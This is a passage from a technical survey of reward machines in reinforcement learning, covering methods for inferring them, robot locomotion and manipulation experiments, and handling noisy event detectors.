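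Neider and colleagues' experiments give some idea of that cost. They let a person supply advice in the form of automata that mark which label sequences might earn a positive reward. The search considers only machines that agree with the advice, and the algorithm drops any advice that a trace contradicts. (LARL-RM later obtained similar hints from a language model.) The task was to visit points b, d, b and g in an office grid, and this version used an exact SAT-based search:

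| Advice | Median steps to an optimal policy | Median time spent on inference (seconds) | Average number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (JIRP) | 454,500 | 149.0 | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Without advice, the agent needed about three times as many steps as with the full sequence. Partial advice eliminated most of the extra steps.

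In a second task, a taxi had to carry a passenger from A to B, and JIRP without advice never reached the optimal reward. One label meant "at B with the passenger there", which is true exactly when the task succeeds. The smallest machine gives a reward of 1 for that label. It always gives the correct reward, so no counterexample appears, but it doesn't record whether the passenger is in the taxi. The agent couldn't see this either, so the objection from LRM applies in full. With advice about A, JIRP learned a machine with a separate pick-up stage, and the agent then learned the task.

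### Subgoal automata

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* presents ISA (induction of subgoal automata), which uses a similar loop but learns from outcomes instead of numerical rewards. The environment signals when the agent has reached the goal or a dead end, such as a broken decoration. The automaton must finish in its accepting state on every successful trace, in its rejecting state on every failed one, and in neither on a trace that ended before either outcome. When ISA trains a policy with QRM, it assumes a reward of 1 for entering the accepting state and 0 otherwise.

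ISA uses answer set programming to find the automaton. In this method, a programmer states a problem as logical rules and a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy them. Each trace becomes a list of facts, such as "office observed at step 5", and fixed background rules describe how any automaton runs. A program called ILASP searches for the smallest set of additional rules, describing edges and their conditions, that gives every trace the right outcome.

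The conditions are formulas such as "coffee and not office", so one edge can cover many labels, whereas the SAT encoding lists each label separately. Short conditions can also contain mistakes that no trace reveals. In the paper's example of a smallest automaton for the coffee task, breaking a decoration at the start counts as failure only if the same square has no coffee. This mistake is harmless in that grid because no square has both, but it would matter in a grid where one did.

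ISA adds a state only when no automaton of the current size fits, which keeps the automaton as small as possible for a given limit on parallel edges. It also avoids searching through automata that differ only in their state names. For example, an automaton for visiting A, B, C and D in order has three intermediate states, whose names can be arranged in six ways. ISA keeps only one of these versions by numbering states in the order a breadth-first search from u₀ reaches them.

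In tests on gridworlds and on problems with continuous states, agents that learned their automaton earned about the same average reward by the end of training as agents with a handmade one. ISA resets its Q-functions every time the automaton changes, so each change requires extra training.

### Choosing which sequences to test

JIRP and ISA revise their machines only when a counterexample turns up. L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, instead chooses which sequences to test. Gaon and Brafman adapted it to reinforcement learning in 2020, as did Zhe Xu and colleagues in 2021.

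Suppose that every delivery of coffee earns 1 and the agent can then start again. L* fills in a table of the reward for each possible next event:

| Events so far | Reward if coffee comes next | Reward if the office comes next | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | u₀ |
| coffee | 0 | 1 | u₁ |
| office | 0 | 0 | u₀ |
| coffee, coffee | 0 | 1 | u₁ |
| coffee, office | 0 | 0 | u₀ |

Rows with the same rewards become one machine state. Six runs of at most three events are enough to fill in the table, which determines every entry that the two original traces did not.

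L* then needs a teacher that either confirms the machine or supplies a counterexample. A reinforcement learner has no such teacher, so it has to train with the machine and watch for a reward that differs from the machine's prediction, much as JIRP does.

Tests can also be hard to carry out. To find the reward for the sequence coffee, coffee, office, the agent must trigger those events in that order with no others in between. This is easy in a small grid, but a robot that hasn't yet learned to reach the office may need many attempts to fill in one entry. Wu and colleagues point out another limit of Gaon and Brafman's method, which is that it learns automata that only accept or reject a sequence, not machines that output rewards.

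### How much data two machines need

Wu and colleagues' method uses a fixed set of traces to infer a reward machine and a transition machine for hidden changes in the environment. It provably recovers the smallest correct machines if the traces visit every machine state, use every transition, and include, for any two histories that lead to different states, an action that shows the difference. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The designer can't check them in advance because they refer to the machines that the method has yet to find.

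On a 25 × 25 grid, the method took about 7 minutes with 1,000 traces and 70 with 10,000. Those times depend on deleting labels that the designer knows can't change the machine state, such as "no event". Without that step, learning from the larger data set took over 18 hours and produced a transition machine with eight states instead of seven. On the smaller set, also without that step, the program had passed 250 states and was still running after 48 hours. After the full procedure, a Q-learner that received the states of both machines learned an optimal policy.

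*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024), by Hyde and Santos, presents the integer-programming method that was slow in Wu and colleagues' comparison. The method needs no propositions because it learns directly from the recorded data which events change the machine state. The designer therefore doesn't have to write event detectors, but the method still needs the rewards.

### Inferring the machine from behaviour

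Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), by Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, applies this idea to reward machines. The learner knows the labels and the expert's policy but does not observe the rewards or the machine state. Their *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also removes the labels, so the learner must infer the labelling function along with the machine.

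Both rely on the fact that if an expert acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, the machine must be in different states. For example, the robot that shuttles between A and B acts differently at the midpoint depending on which end it last reached. The learner collects many such pairs of histories and gives them to a SAT solver as constraints. If the expert acts the same way after both histories, the pair adds no constraint, because the expert may take the same action in two different machine states.

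A learner can at best use an expert's behaviour to find a reward machine under which the expert's policy is optimal, which may not be the original machine. For example, potential-based shaping changes the rewards but not the optimal policy, so observing the expert can't reveal it. The names of states and propositions are also arbitrary. In the 2026 paper, the solver recovers only the transitions and the labelling function, and a separate inverse reinforcement learning step has to supply the rewards.

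If the environment has S states and the reward machine has at most U, histories of up to S × U² steps contain all the useful constraints. The environment, the true machine and a candidate machine running side by side can be in at most S × U × U combinations of states, so a longer history must repeat one. Removing the steps between the two occurrences doesn't change where either machine ends up.

For a 4 × 4 grid and four machine states, the limit is 256 steps. The number of histories grows exponentially with length, so listing all of them up to that limit is infeasible, but the experiments needed much shorter histories. In one task, where a robot patrolled four areas in order, histories of up to nine steps left 36 solutions, all of which were the true machine and labelling with the names changed. Even at that length, 414 million pairs of histories required different machine states, and storing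 these pairs took 25 gigabytes.

Shehab and colleagues reduced this by choosing which histories to examine. Their algorithm keeps a sample of candidate machines and looks for a pair of histories that about half the candidates place in the same state. If the expert acts differently after those two histories, that half is wrong. With 200 candidates, the algorithm narrowed the possibilities to the true solution by a depth of 13 steps in 29 of 30 trials. Storage for the pairs fell to 0.15 gigabytes, and average running time from about two hours to one.

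These experiments assume that the learner knows the environment's transition probabilities and the exact probability of each expert action after each history it examines. They also assume that the expert is optimal for a reward that includes a bonus for randomness, as in SAC. With a real robot or person, the learner would have to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of runs. It would also need a method for continuous states, which the 2026 paper leaves to future work. Learning from robot demonstrations has so far relied on simpler machines.

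### Which methods still need a reward

Most of these methods save the designer from writing the machine but not from defining the reward:

| Method | What it learns from | Does someone have to define the reward first? | Does someone have to write event detectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIRP | labels and rewards | yes | yes |
| ISA | labels, successes and failures | only a test for success and failure | yes |
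| L*-based methods | labels and rewards for chosen sequences | yes | yes |
| Wu and colleagues | observations, actions, labels and rewards | yes | yes |
| *Detecting Hidden Triggers* | recorded data with rewards | yes | no |
| *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* | labels and an expert's policy | no | yes |
| Shehab and colleagues (2026) | environment states and an expert's policy | no | no |

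The first five methods need a reward or success signal during training, so somebody must already have programmed one or be willing to judge each episode. If the designer wrote that program as a sequence of stages, writing the machine directly would be easier than inferring it. Inference makes more sense when a simple test can detect success but nobody knows the stages that lead to it. The last two methods need an expert who can already do the task instead of a reward.

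Having to reproduce every reward exactly is also a problem in continuous control. In the HalfCheetah shuttle task, the torque penalty would almost always give two runs with the same labels different rewards, so no simple reward machine could fit both. Random noise in the reward causes the same problem. To use JIRP on HalfCheetah, a designer would have to infer the reward machine from the lap reward alone, then add the torque penalty back, with its hand-chosen weight, when training the policy. Errors in the labels need a different remedy. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) extends JIRP to agents that are uncertain which events have occurred.

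## 2020 to 2026: results on continuous control and simulated robots

Most results so far come from small grid worlds. Only a few research groups have tried reward machines on simulated robots with joints and motors, and one also ran its trained policies on a real robot.

The meaning of such a result depends on the baseline. Beating a baseline that has only a sparse reward shows that the machine makes rewards easier to find, which a hand-written dense reward might also do. If the baseline has the same reward but no access to the machine state, beating it shows that the agent benefits from that extra information. To show that a machine can replace a weighted-sum reward, researchers would have to compare it with a weighted-sum reward tuned for the same task. None of the robot studies below does this.

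### HalfCheetah: laps and a corridor

Toro Icarte and colleagues published the first of these tests as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022. They trained HalfCheetah on two tasks, with 20 runs per method. The shuttle between A and B gives a reward of 1,000 per lap, and the corridor from B to F gives a reward of 1,000 for reaching F.

The baseline was DDPG on the cross-product. It received the machine state as input and the same sparse reward as the other methods, so it lacked only CRM's synthetic experiences and HRM's sub-policies.

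| Task | DDPG alone | DDPG with CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle: laps by the end of training | no better than random | 9 | about 6 |
| Corridor: steps to reach F | worse than with CRM | 120 in some runs, but unreliable | under 90 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues ran DDPG alone on the shuttle task for 30 million steps, which took more than three days, and it did no better than random. To earn its first reward, the agent has to run to B and back to A by chance. Until then, it learns only from the torque penalty, which it minimizes by standing still.

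With CRM, the robot only has to reach A by chance, which happens far more often than a full lap because the robot starts between the two points.

HRM also finds rewards early, but its sub-policies overshoot A and B, while CRM learns to slow down before the turn. CRM completes nine laps in 1,000 steps, or 111 steps per lap, while HRM completes six, or 167 steps per lap. If the turns account for the whole difference, each of HRM's two turns per lap takes about 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds, longer than CRM's.

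The corridor has no turns, so HRM's tendency to rush does little harm there, while CRM's synthetic experiences contain no reward until the robot first reaches F. CRM still helped a little, possibly because after the first arrival at F, every step along the corridor also trains the network's estimates for the last stage.

These experiments show that CRM and HRM can help a learner succeed despite a very sparse reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test a dense reward, so the experiments don't show that the task required either method. With velocity rewards in the two machine states, DDPG might have learned to shuttle without CRM or HRM.

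### Which learning algorithms work with CRM

DDPG dates from 2015, and later algorithms often learn faster. Sun and Lespérance's *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains* (2023) combined CRM with two of them, SAC and TD3 (twin delayed DDPG). TD3 modifies DDPG to stop it from overestimating Q-values.

SAC needs no change to its learning rule. For each experience, real or synthetic, it moves its Q-values towards the target

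r̄ + γ [ min(Q₁(s′, ū′, ã′), Q₂(s′, ū′, ã′)) − β log π(ã′ | s′, ū′) ]

where r̄ and ū′ are the reward and next machine state for that experience. Q₁ and Q₂ are two networks that estimate the same values, and SAC takes the lower estimate as a guard against overestimation. The last term is the bonus for randomness, and β sets its size. CRM can supply r̄ and ū′ for any machine state, and SAC samples the next action ã′ from its current policy. The target therefore doesn't depend on what the agent really did next.

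Sun and Lespérance tested seven tasks on two simulated robots. One of them, the Ant, has four legs and eight motorised joints, and can move in any direction across a flat surface.

| Body | Task | Order of points |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | B, then back and forth between A and B |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | A, B, C, B, A, and so on without end |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | A, B, C, B, C, D, then stop |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | A or B, then C, D, then stop |
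| Ant | 1 | B, then back and forth between A and B |
| Ant | 2 | A, B, C, B, A, and so on without end |
| Ant | 3 | A or B, then C, D, and back to the point it chose first |

In the last task, the machine has to store a choice the robot made two points earlier, because the correct direction at D depends on it. The machine can do this with seven states before the end: one for the start and three for each choice (heading for C, heading for D, and heading back).

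Each algorithm had ten runs of three million steps on HalfCheetah. In the shuttle task, SAC with CRM matched the best performance of DDPG with CRM after 150,000 steps, up to 20 times faster. After two million steps, its average reward was about 30% higher than that of DDPG with CRM. Its best episodes earned a reward of around 11,000, or about 11 laps, which was three laps more than DDPG with CRM. SAC with CRM also learned fastest and earned the most on the other six tasks, although its learning curves fluctuated more than DDPG's.

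Sun and Lespérance attribute SAC's advantage over DDPG to its exploration. Most of the ways a body with many joints can move are slow, and a learner that stops exploring early may settle for a poor gait. SAC learns a random policy and receives a bonus for keeping it random, whereas DDPG learns a single action for each situation. The advantage was larger on the Ant, which has more joints and can move in more directions.

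HRM did reasonably well on HalfCheetah but failed on the Ant. Its sub-policies used DDPG, but DDPG with CRM earned substantial rewards on the same Ant tasks, so DDPG alone can't explain the failure. Sun and Lespérance argue that when the body is more complex, the best way to reach the next point differs more from the best overall policy.

TD3 with CRM did badly everywhere. Sun and Lespérance suggest two causes: TD3 uses the lower of two Q-estimates, which may undervalue the rare actions that move the machine to a new state, and it adds noise to the next action when it computes its targets. But SAC, which did best, also uses the lower of two estimates and samples random actions. Poor settings are at least as likely a cause, since Sun and Lespérance used uniform parameters and say that more tuning could improve the results. They also say that TD3 works on the easier tasks without CRM's synthetic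 experiences. If these tasks include the shuttle, CRM is not always necessary there.

PPO with counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) learned very poorly, as one would expect, since PPO needs data from its current policy and CRM adds experiences that the policy did not generate.

Adding CRM to SAC and DDPG greatly improved both on the first two HalfCheetah tasks. The baselines without CRM again had the same sparse reward and could see the reward machine's state. CRM probably helps in a similar way in Task 3, because a robot that runs to D too early earns nothing but still produces a synthetic reward for the last stage.

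In Task 4, by contrast, the robot starts between A and B and must pass B and then C to reach D, so it is always in the last stage when it first gets there. As in the corridor, CRM therefore can't produce a reward before the robot earns a real one. SAC with CRM still did best on this task, which suggests that SAC's exploration matters more than the synthetic experiences when the goal is fairly close. On the longer corridor to F, SAC with CRM seldom reaches the end, and HRM remains the best choice.

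### A gait as a two-state machine

The reward machines for HalfCheetah describe where the body should go, but a reward machine can also describe how a body should move. *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies* (DeFazio and Zhang, 2021) uses one to specify the gait of a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog.

In a trot, the robot lifts one diagonal pair of feet and then the other. When all four feet are on the ground, the pair it should lift next depends on the pair it lifted last. Two machine states are enough to record this:

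| State | Feet in the air | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | front left and back right only | q₁ | 10,000 × tanh(Δx) |
| q₀ | any other combination | q₀ | Δx − 0.001 × energy |
| q₁ | front right and back left only | q₀ | 10,000 × tanh(Δx) |
| q₁ | any other combination | q₁ | Δx − 0.001 × energy |

Here Δx is the distance in metres that the robot moves forwards during the step, and a foot counts as in the air at a height of 5 centimetres or more. To get a pace, the designer replaces the diagonal pairs with the left and right pairs, and to get a bound, with the front and back pairs. The rest of the machine stays the same.

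DeFazio and Zhang trained SAC on the cross-product, without CRM or HRM, for five million steps in each of five runs per gait. They compared it with four baselines:

| Baseline | Reward | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| No-Gait | walking reward only (distance minus energy) | current sensor readings |
| Gait-Naive | same as the machine's | current sensor readings |
| Gait-3T | same as the machine's | three steps of sensor readings |
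| Gait-Augmented | same as the machine's | current sensor readings and which feet are in the air |

Three of these use the same reward but hide the machine state from the agent, to test whether the agent benefits from seeing it. No-Gait uses a simple dense reward that doesn't specify a gait.

The agent with the reward machine state collected reward faster than the baselines in trotting and bounding, and did about as well as the Gait-Augmented baseline in pacing. The number of correct pose changes in 100 steps followed the same pattern. But the trained robots did not travel as far as they could have, and DeFazio and Zhang describe a trade-off between keeping to the gait and walking fast.

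The reward explains much of that loss. The robot acts 24 times a second, so at half a metre per second it moves about 2 centimetres per step. An ordinary step then earns at most 0.02, while a step that changes the pose earns about 200, so the distance covered between pose changes adds almost nothing to the total reward.

In an episode of 100 steps, a robot that moves 1 centimetre per step and changes pose every fourth step travels 1 metre and earns about 25 × 100 = 2,500. A robot that moves 2 centimetres per step and changes pose every tenth step travels 2 metres but earns only about 10 × 200 = 2,000. The reward therefore favours short, hurried strides, although the task does not require them.

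### Six gaits and a real robot

*Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules* (DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang, 2024), the published version, addresses this flaw and adds three gaits: an ordinary walk and two that the researchers describe as new, Three-One and Half-Bound. Half of the reward machines have two states, and none has more than five.

A command to the robot controls the rhythm by setting the minimum number of time steps between pose changes. The machine can't change state before then, even if the right feet are in the air. For most gaits the command ranges from 6 to 12 steps. The policy runs at 50 steps per second, so one cycle of a trot takes at least 0.24 to 0.48 seconds. The agent also has to see how many steps have passed since the last change, or the reward would again depend on something hidden from it.

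The new walking reward is a weighted sum of eight terms, which the team took from an existing training environment:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded forward velocity | +1.0 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | +0.5 |
| Time each foot spends in the air | +1.0 |
| Vertical velocity, squared | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch velocity, squared | −0.05 |
| Change between successive actions, squared | −0.01 |
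| Joint torques, squared | −0.0002 |
| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 |

On any step that changes the machine state, the robot gets this sum multiplied by 1,000. The machine therefore keeps the weighted sum and determines when it counts for more. If the robot changes pose every tenth step and walks equally well throughout, the steps with a pose change supply 99% of its reward. The multiplier also makes the reward for changing pose depend on how well the robot is walking, since a pose change while the sum is negative brings a penalty 1,000 times as large as the same sum would on an ordinary step.

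DeFazio and colleagues trained each gait with PPO in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics cards. They ran 4,096 robots in parallel on uneven ground, with five random seeds per gait. They trained most gaits for 100 million steps, and Half-Bound for more. PPO can't use CRM's synthetic experiences, so the agent benefits from the reward machine only by observing the machine's state and receiving its rewards.

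The three baseline agents had the same reward but did not receive the machine state. The first received nothing in its place, the second received data on which feet were on the ground, and the third received that data and the previous 12 steps of observations. The agent with the machine state learned faster than the baselines on all six gaits. The gap was large on the three gaits with more complex foot patterns (Half-Bound, Walk and Three-One) and widest on Half-Bound.

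The baseline with a history did no better than the other two. Its twelve steps usually included the last change of pose, which in principle was enough to determine what to do next. But the history made the input many times larger, and the network didn't learn to pick out the relevant part within the training time. A machine state provides the same information in a few extra inputs.

DeFazio and colleagues then measured how the six gaits performed on different terrain. They ran every policy for 20,000 simulated seconds on each terrain, and these are some of the averages:

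| Gait | Energy per metre, flat | Energy per metre, steep uphill | Falls, steep uphill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 2,165 | 5,232 | 5.5 |
| Bound | 4,658 | 5,119 | 5.7 |
| Pace | 2,999 | 3,489 | 3.1 |
| Walk | 4,272 | 6,049 | 2.7 |
| Three-One | 3,146 | 4,119 | 3.2 |
| Half-Bound | 4,873 | 5,936 | 7.9 |

Trotting uses the least energy on flat ground, but pacing uses a third less energy on a steep climb. This supports letting a designer choose the gait, because an ordinary locomotion reward produces whichever gait the learner happens to find. Robots with a walking gait fell the fewest times on steep ground, probably partly because they moved at half the speed of the others.

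All six policies also worked on a real A1 on an outdoor concrete path, without further training. A person steered the robot with a joystick and changed the rhythm as it moved, and the feet touched the ground in the intended order. To prepare the policies, DeFazio and colleagues had varied the friction, pushed the robots and added noise to their observations during training. The trials were demonstrations, with no success rates or speed measurements, but they show that policies trained with a reward machine over foot contacts can transfer to hardware. The event detectors were simple because the A1 has a force sensor in each foot.

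DeFazio and colleagues don't compare their reward machines with a dense reward designed for a particular gait. Margolis and Agrawal published such a reward in 2023, which sets when each leg should swing and stand. DeFazio and colleagues object that it supports only gaits with two beats per cycle and needs timings for each leg, while their machines need only the order of contacts. But trotting, pacing and bounding are all two-beat gaits, so the researchers could have compared the two methods on those. The 2024 paper also has no equivalent of No-Gait, so it doesn't show how much speed or tracking accuracy the robot loses by keeping to a gait.

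Atasever, Bakirci and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim without a reward machine. In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, they describe each gait with constraints in signal temporal logic, including safety bounds and synchronisation rules. This logic can express rules about real-valued quantities over time, such as "the body stays at least 25 centimetres above the ground". A program can calculate how far a movement is from breaking such a rule, so the rule can provide a dense reward. An automaton that reads true-or-false propositions can't provide that degree of detail by itself.

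### Stacking blocks from camera images

In the gait experiments, the machine state supplies memory. Camacho and colleagues (2021) found that it can help even in robotic manipulation tasks that need no memory. They simulated a UR5 robot arm that has to stack or sort coloured blocks on a table, using images from an overhead camera.

In this experiment, the agent selects one pixel in a 320 × 160 image and chooses whether to pick up or put down a block there, which gives 102,400 possible actions. A fixed routine then moves the arm. Because the action space is discrete, unlike in the earlier continuous-control experiments, the team could use DQN, with one large network for picking and another for placing.

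They built the machine from demonstrations in two stages:

1. Event detectors turn every moment of each demonstration into a label, such as "red block in the gripper, blue block on the table". Each distinct label becomes a machine state, and an edge joins any two labels that follow each other.
2. The program adds distance-to-goal shaping to this graph.

People still supply the detectors and the demonstrations, but they don't write the reward machine's edges. In the sorting task, the arm has to place three blocks in their own bins. If each block can be on the table, in its bin or in the gripper, and the gripper holds at most one block, there are 20 possible states, eight with an empty gripper and 12 with a block in it. The demonstrations need to cover only the states that the robot is likely to encounter.

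The machine state here depends only on the current label, so it adds no memory. The team separated its contribution from that of the shaped reward by training four versions of DQN, all of which also learned from the demonstrations:

| Version | Reward | Sees the machine state? |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1 at the goal | no |
| DQN(RS) | shaped by the machine | no |
| DQN(AS) | 1 at the goal | yes |
| DQRM | shaped by the machine | yes |

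The ablation includes both a sparse reward and the same dense reward without the machine state, but that dense reward comes from the machine and was not tuned by hand.

The simplest task was to stack one red block on another. DQN learned poor policies, and DQN(RS) did not become reliable either, even though its reward told it after every action whether it had made progress. The networks' Q-values show why. With the discount factor of 0.7, the best values for each kind of action in one episode were:

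| Situation | Action | Correct value | DQRM | DQN(RS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both blocks on the table | pick | 0 | −0.021 | −0.073 |
| both blocks on the table | place | −0.147 | −0.152 | −0.090 |
| one block in the gripper | pick | −0.21 | −0.355 | −0.150 |
| one block in the gripper | place | 0 | −0.061 | −0.112 |

DQRM and DQN(RS) both rank the right action above the wrong one in both situations. But the gap between the two actions is 0.131 and 0.294 for DQRM, compared with 0.017 and 0.038 for DQN(RS), so a small error is enough to make DQN(RS) choose the wrong action.

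Camacho and colleagues trace the problem to the demonstrations, where every action is good and has a value of zero. Both networks therefore first learn to assign red pixels a value of zero. To choose between picking and placing, the agent must distinguish images with one red block from images with two. It sees few examples of the mistakes that would teach it this distinction, such as trying to pick up a second block while already holding one.

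They tested this explanation by changing the blocks. With a green block and a red one, DQN(RS) improved but still produced similar values before and after the pick. With blocks of different sizes, it learned the task. In the last version, the simulator changed the colour of the blocks whenever the gripper held one, and DQN(RS) did as well as DQRM. The network could always represent the right policy and only needed a clearer signal of which stage the task had reached, which the machine state provides without changing how the blocks look.

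The advantage was greatest on the three-block sorting task, which takes six correct actions in a row. DQRM learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps, while DQN(RS) needed 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate. DQN(AS), which had the machine state but only the sparse reward, never learned a good policy. The shaped reward was therefore necessary on this task, and adding the machine state cut the number of training steps to about a fifth.

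A hand-written dense reward could presumably have replaced the shaping. Adding the machine state to the input would still have helped, since the network had trouble recognising the stage, not finding a reward. The Meta-World tests of generated machines also lacked a hand-written dense reward as a baseline.

### Machines with physical quantities

All the machines above change state only when an event occurs. *Physics-Informed Reward Machines* (Ajeleye, Trivedi and Zamani, 2025) adds quantities that change continuously according to a known physical law. A state now consists of a stage, as before, and a list of real numbers. Each stage has a differential equation that determines how those numbers change while the machine is in that stage.

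Their example is an office robot that has to deliver coffee and mail before the coffee gets cold. After the robot picks up the coffee, the machine computes the temperature T from Newton's law of cooling,

dT/dt = −α (T − Tₑ)

where Tₑ is the temperature of the surroundings and α depends on the cup. The robot earns its reward only if T is above a limit on delivery. If the coffee gets too cold, the machine enters a terminal state.

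Suppose the coffee starts at 80°C, the limit is 60°C, α is 0.05 per second and the robot takes one step per second. In a room at 20°C, the temperature after t seconds is 20 + 60e^(−0.05t), so the robot has 8 steps to deliver the coffee. In a room at 40°C it has 13. A longer route through warm rooms can therefore succeed where a shorter one through cold rooms fails. An ordinary reward machine could reward delivery within a fixed number of steps, but that number would be wrong for one of the rooms.

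CRM and reward shaping still work because the learner has the equation and can use it to calculate, from one real step, what would have happened at any other stage and temperature. There are infinitely many temperatures, so Ajeleye and colleagues round the continuous quantities to a finite set of values and sample from these. For example, with four stages and whole degrees from 20 to 80, one step could produce 244 experiences. Rounding makes the machine finite again, but far larger than anyone would write by hand.

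The clocks in timed reward machines, which advance by one every second, are a simple case of the same idea. Physical quantities are more useful when the reward depends on something the robot can't observe directly but an engineer can model.

Ajeleye and colleagues tested the method on the office grid, a pair of connected water tanks, the heating of five rooms and traffic on a network of five roads. They report that synthetic experiences and shaping made agents collect reward sooner in both the discrete and the continuous environments. The continuous tasks are standard problems in control engineering, with far simpler dynamics than a legged robot. The benefit also depends on the model being accurate. If the cup loses heat faster than α implies, the machine will reward the robot for delivering cold coffee, and the synthetic experiences will repeat that error at every temperature.

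## 2022 to 2026: noisy, missing and learned event detectors

The robots in the last section had nearly perfect event detectors, which used inputs such as exact positions from a simulator or readings from force sensors in the feet. A robot that judges from a camera image whether it is holding coffee will sometimes be wrong, but QRM, CRM and LRM all assume that events are detected without error.

A reward machine can turn a brief error into a lasting one. A policy without memory that misreads one image may act wrongly for one step and recover at the next. But if a misread image moves a reward machine to the wrong state, the agent pursues the wrong stage of the task until some event moves the machine again.

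### How small errors add up

If the coffee detector gives a false alarm on 1% of steps without coffee, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 such steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A false alarm moves the machine from u₀ to u₁, and the agent heads for the office without coffee. The machine has no edge from u₁ back to u₀, so later observations cannot correct the mistake. A missed detection does less harm, because the agent can step onto the coffee square again.

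The same faulty labels do more damage if they also determine the reward during training. Suppose the agent starts next to the office, γ is 0.99, and fetching real coffee takes 100 steps. A real delivery is worth 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37. Waiting beside the office for a false alarm and then stepping inside is worth about 0.50, so the agent does better by never fetching coffee. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* cites experiments from 2023 in which label errors made agents skip necessary stages or pursue the wrong ones.

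### A probability for each machine state

An agent that can't be sure of the machine state can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state. Let b(u) be the current probability of machine state u, and let p(σ) be the probability, given the detectors' output, that the true label is σ. After each step the agent computes

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) × p(σ) × [δᵤ(u, σ) = u′]

where the sum runs over all machine states u and labels σ, and the bracket is 1 if σ takes the machine from u to u′ and 0 otherwise. The policy receives the belief as input in place of the machine state.

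The probability p(σ) depends on how common the event is as well as on the detector's accuracy. The 2026 paper gives an example with 108 squares, two of which have coffee, and a detector that is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is there. If every square is equally likely, the probability of a correct alarm is 0.99 × 2/108 = 0.0183 and that of a false alarm is 0.01 × 106/108 = 0.0098, so only 65% of alarms are correct. The office takes up one square, so an office detector of the same quality would be correct in 48% of its alarms.

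This table follows the belief through two alarms, leaving out probabilities below 0.1%:

| Event | u₀ (no coffee) | u₁ (carrying coffee) | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the coffee detector fires | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| the office detector fires | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The machine has reached the end only if both alarms are correct, which has a probability of 0.65 × 0.48 = 0.31. With a reward of 1 for a delivery, the expected reward for the last step is also 0.31. These figures would be too low for an agent that has learned to walk straight to the coffee, because it is on that square far more often than 2 times in 108.

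### Errors that repeat

The update formula treats errors at successive steps as independent, which they often aren't. If a detector mistakes an empty cup for a full one, it will probably make the same mistake at the next step. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* illustrates the problem with a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose the robot digs repeatedly at a square to which it assigns a 30% chance of holding gold. The formula raises its belief that it has gold to 0.30 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten (1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs). But the square either holds gold or doesn't, so the correct belief stays at 0.30.

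The formula also can't reverse a mistake, because it moves probability only along the machine's edges, and no edge leads from "has gold" back to "no gold yet". If the robot later learns for certain that it dug up pyrite, its belief that it has gold should fall to zero but doesn't.

The paper compares three ways of estimating the machine state:

- Naive takes the detectors' best guess at each step and moves the machine as if that guess were certain.
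- Independent belief updating (IBU) uses the formula above.
- Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) trains a recurrent network to predict the probability of each machine state from the whole history, so it can learn which errors repeat.

A better detector makes the best policy easier to learn but doesn't change that policy, because the detector's output depends only on observations and actions the agent already has.

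The tests cover the gold mine and three larger environments. In Traffic Light, a car has to fetch a package and drive home without running a red light, but its only camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light while reversing. In Kitchen, a robot has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done with a probability of one in three, and the robot can't tell until it enters the kitchen. The agents learned these behaviours:

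| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | digs up nearby pyrite and goes to the depot | digs at the same squares repeatedly | digs at several squares, then goes to the depot |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |

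Naive fails at the junction because the light is red less than half the time, so it always predicts that the car has done nothing wrong. IBU fails in Kitchen because it treats every step outside the kitchen as a new chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, it puts the probability that all three are done at 95%, when the correct figure is 4%. Naive also wrongly predicts that no chore is done, but that error sends the robot into the kitchen to check.

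The fourth environment, Colour Matching, has continuous actions. A simulated robot car must touch the pillar whose colour matches an instruction and then enter a portal. All three methods learned the task, although Naive and IBU estimated the machine state less accurately than TDM on trajectories from a random policy. The detectors were least certain at the edge of the contact range, and the trained agent could drive closer to the pillar. Agents can therefore learn to avoid some situations where their detectors are unreliable.

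In all four environments, TDM did about as well as an agent with perfect labels, while agents with memory but no machine made little progress. But TDM's network learns to predict the states of one machine, so a new network must be trained for each new machine. In each of the three larger environments, the researchers gave all three methods equivalent training data from 2,000 episodes (between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps), with the true labels and machine states recorded. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training the detectors during reinforcement learning. The agents also received true rewards throughout training and could do without true labels only after training ended.

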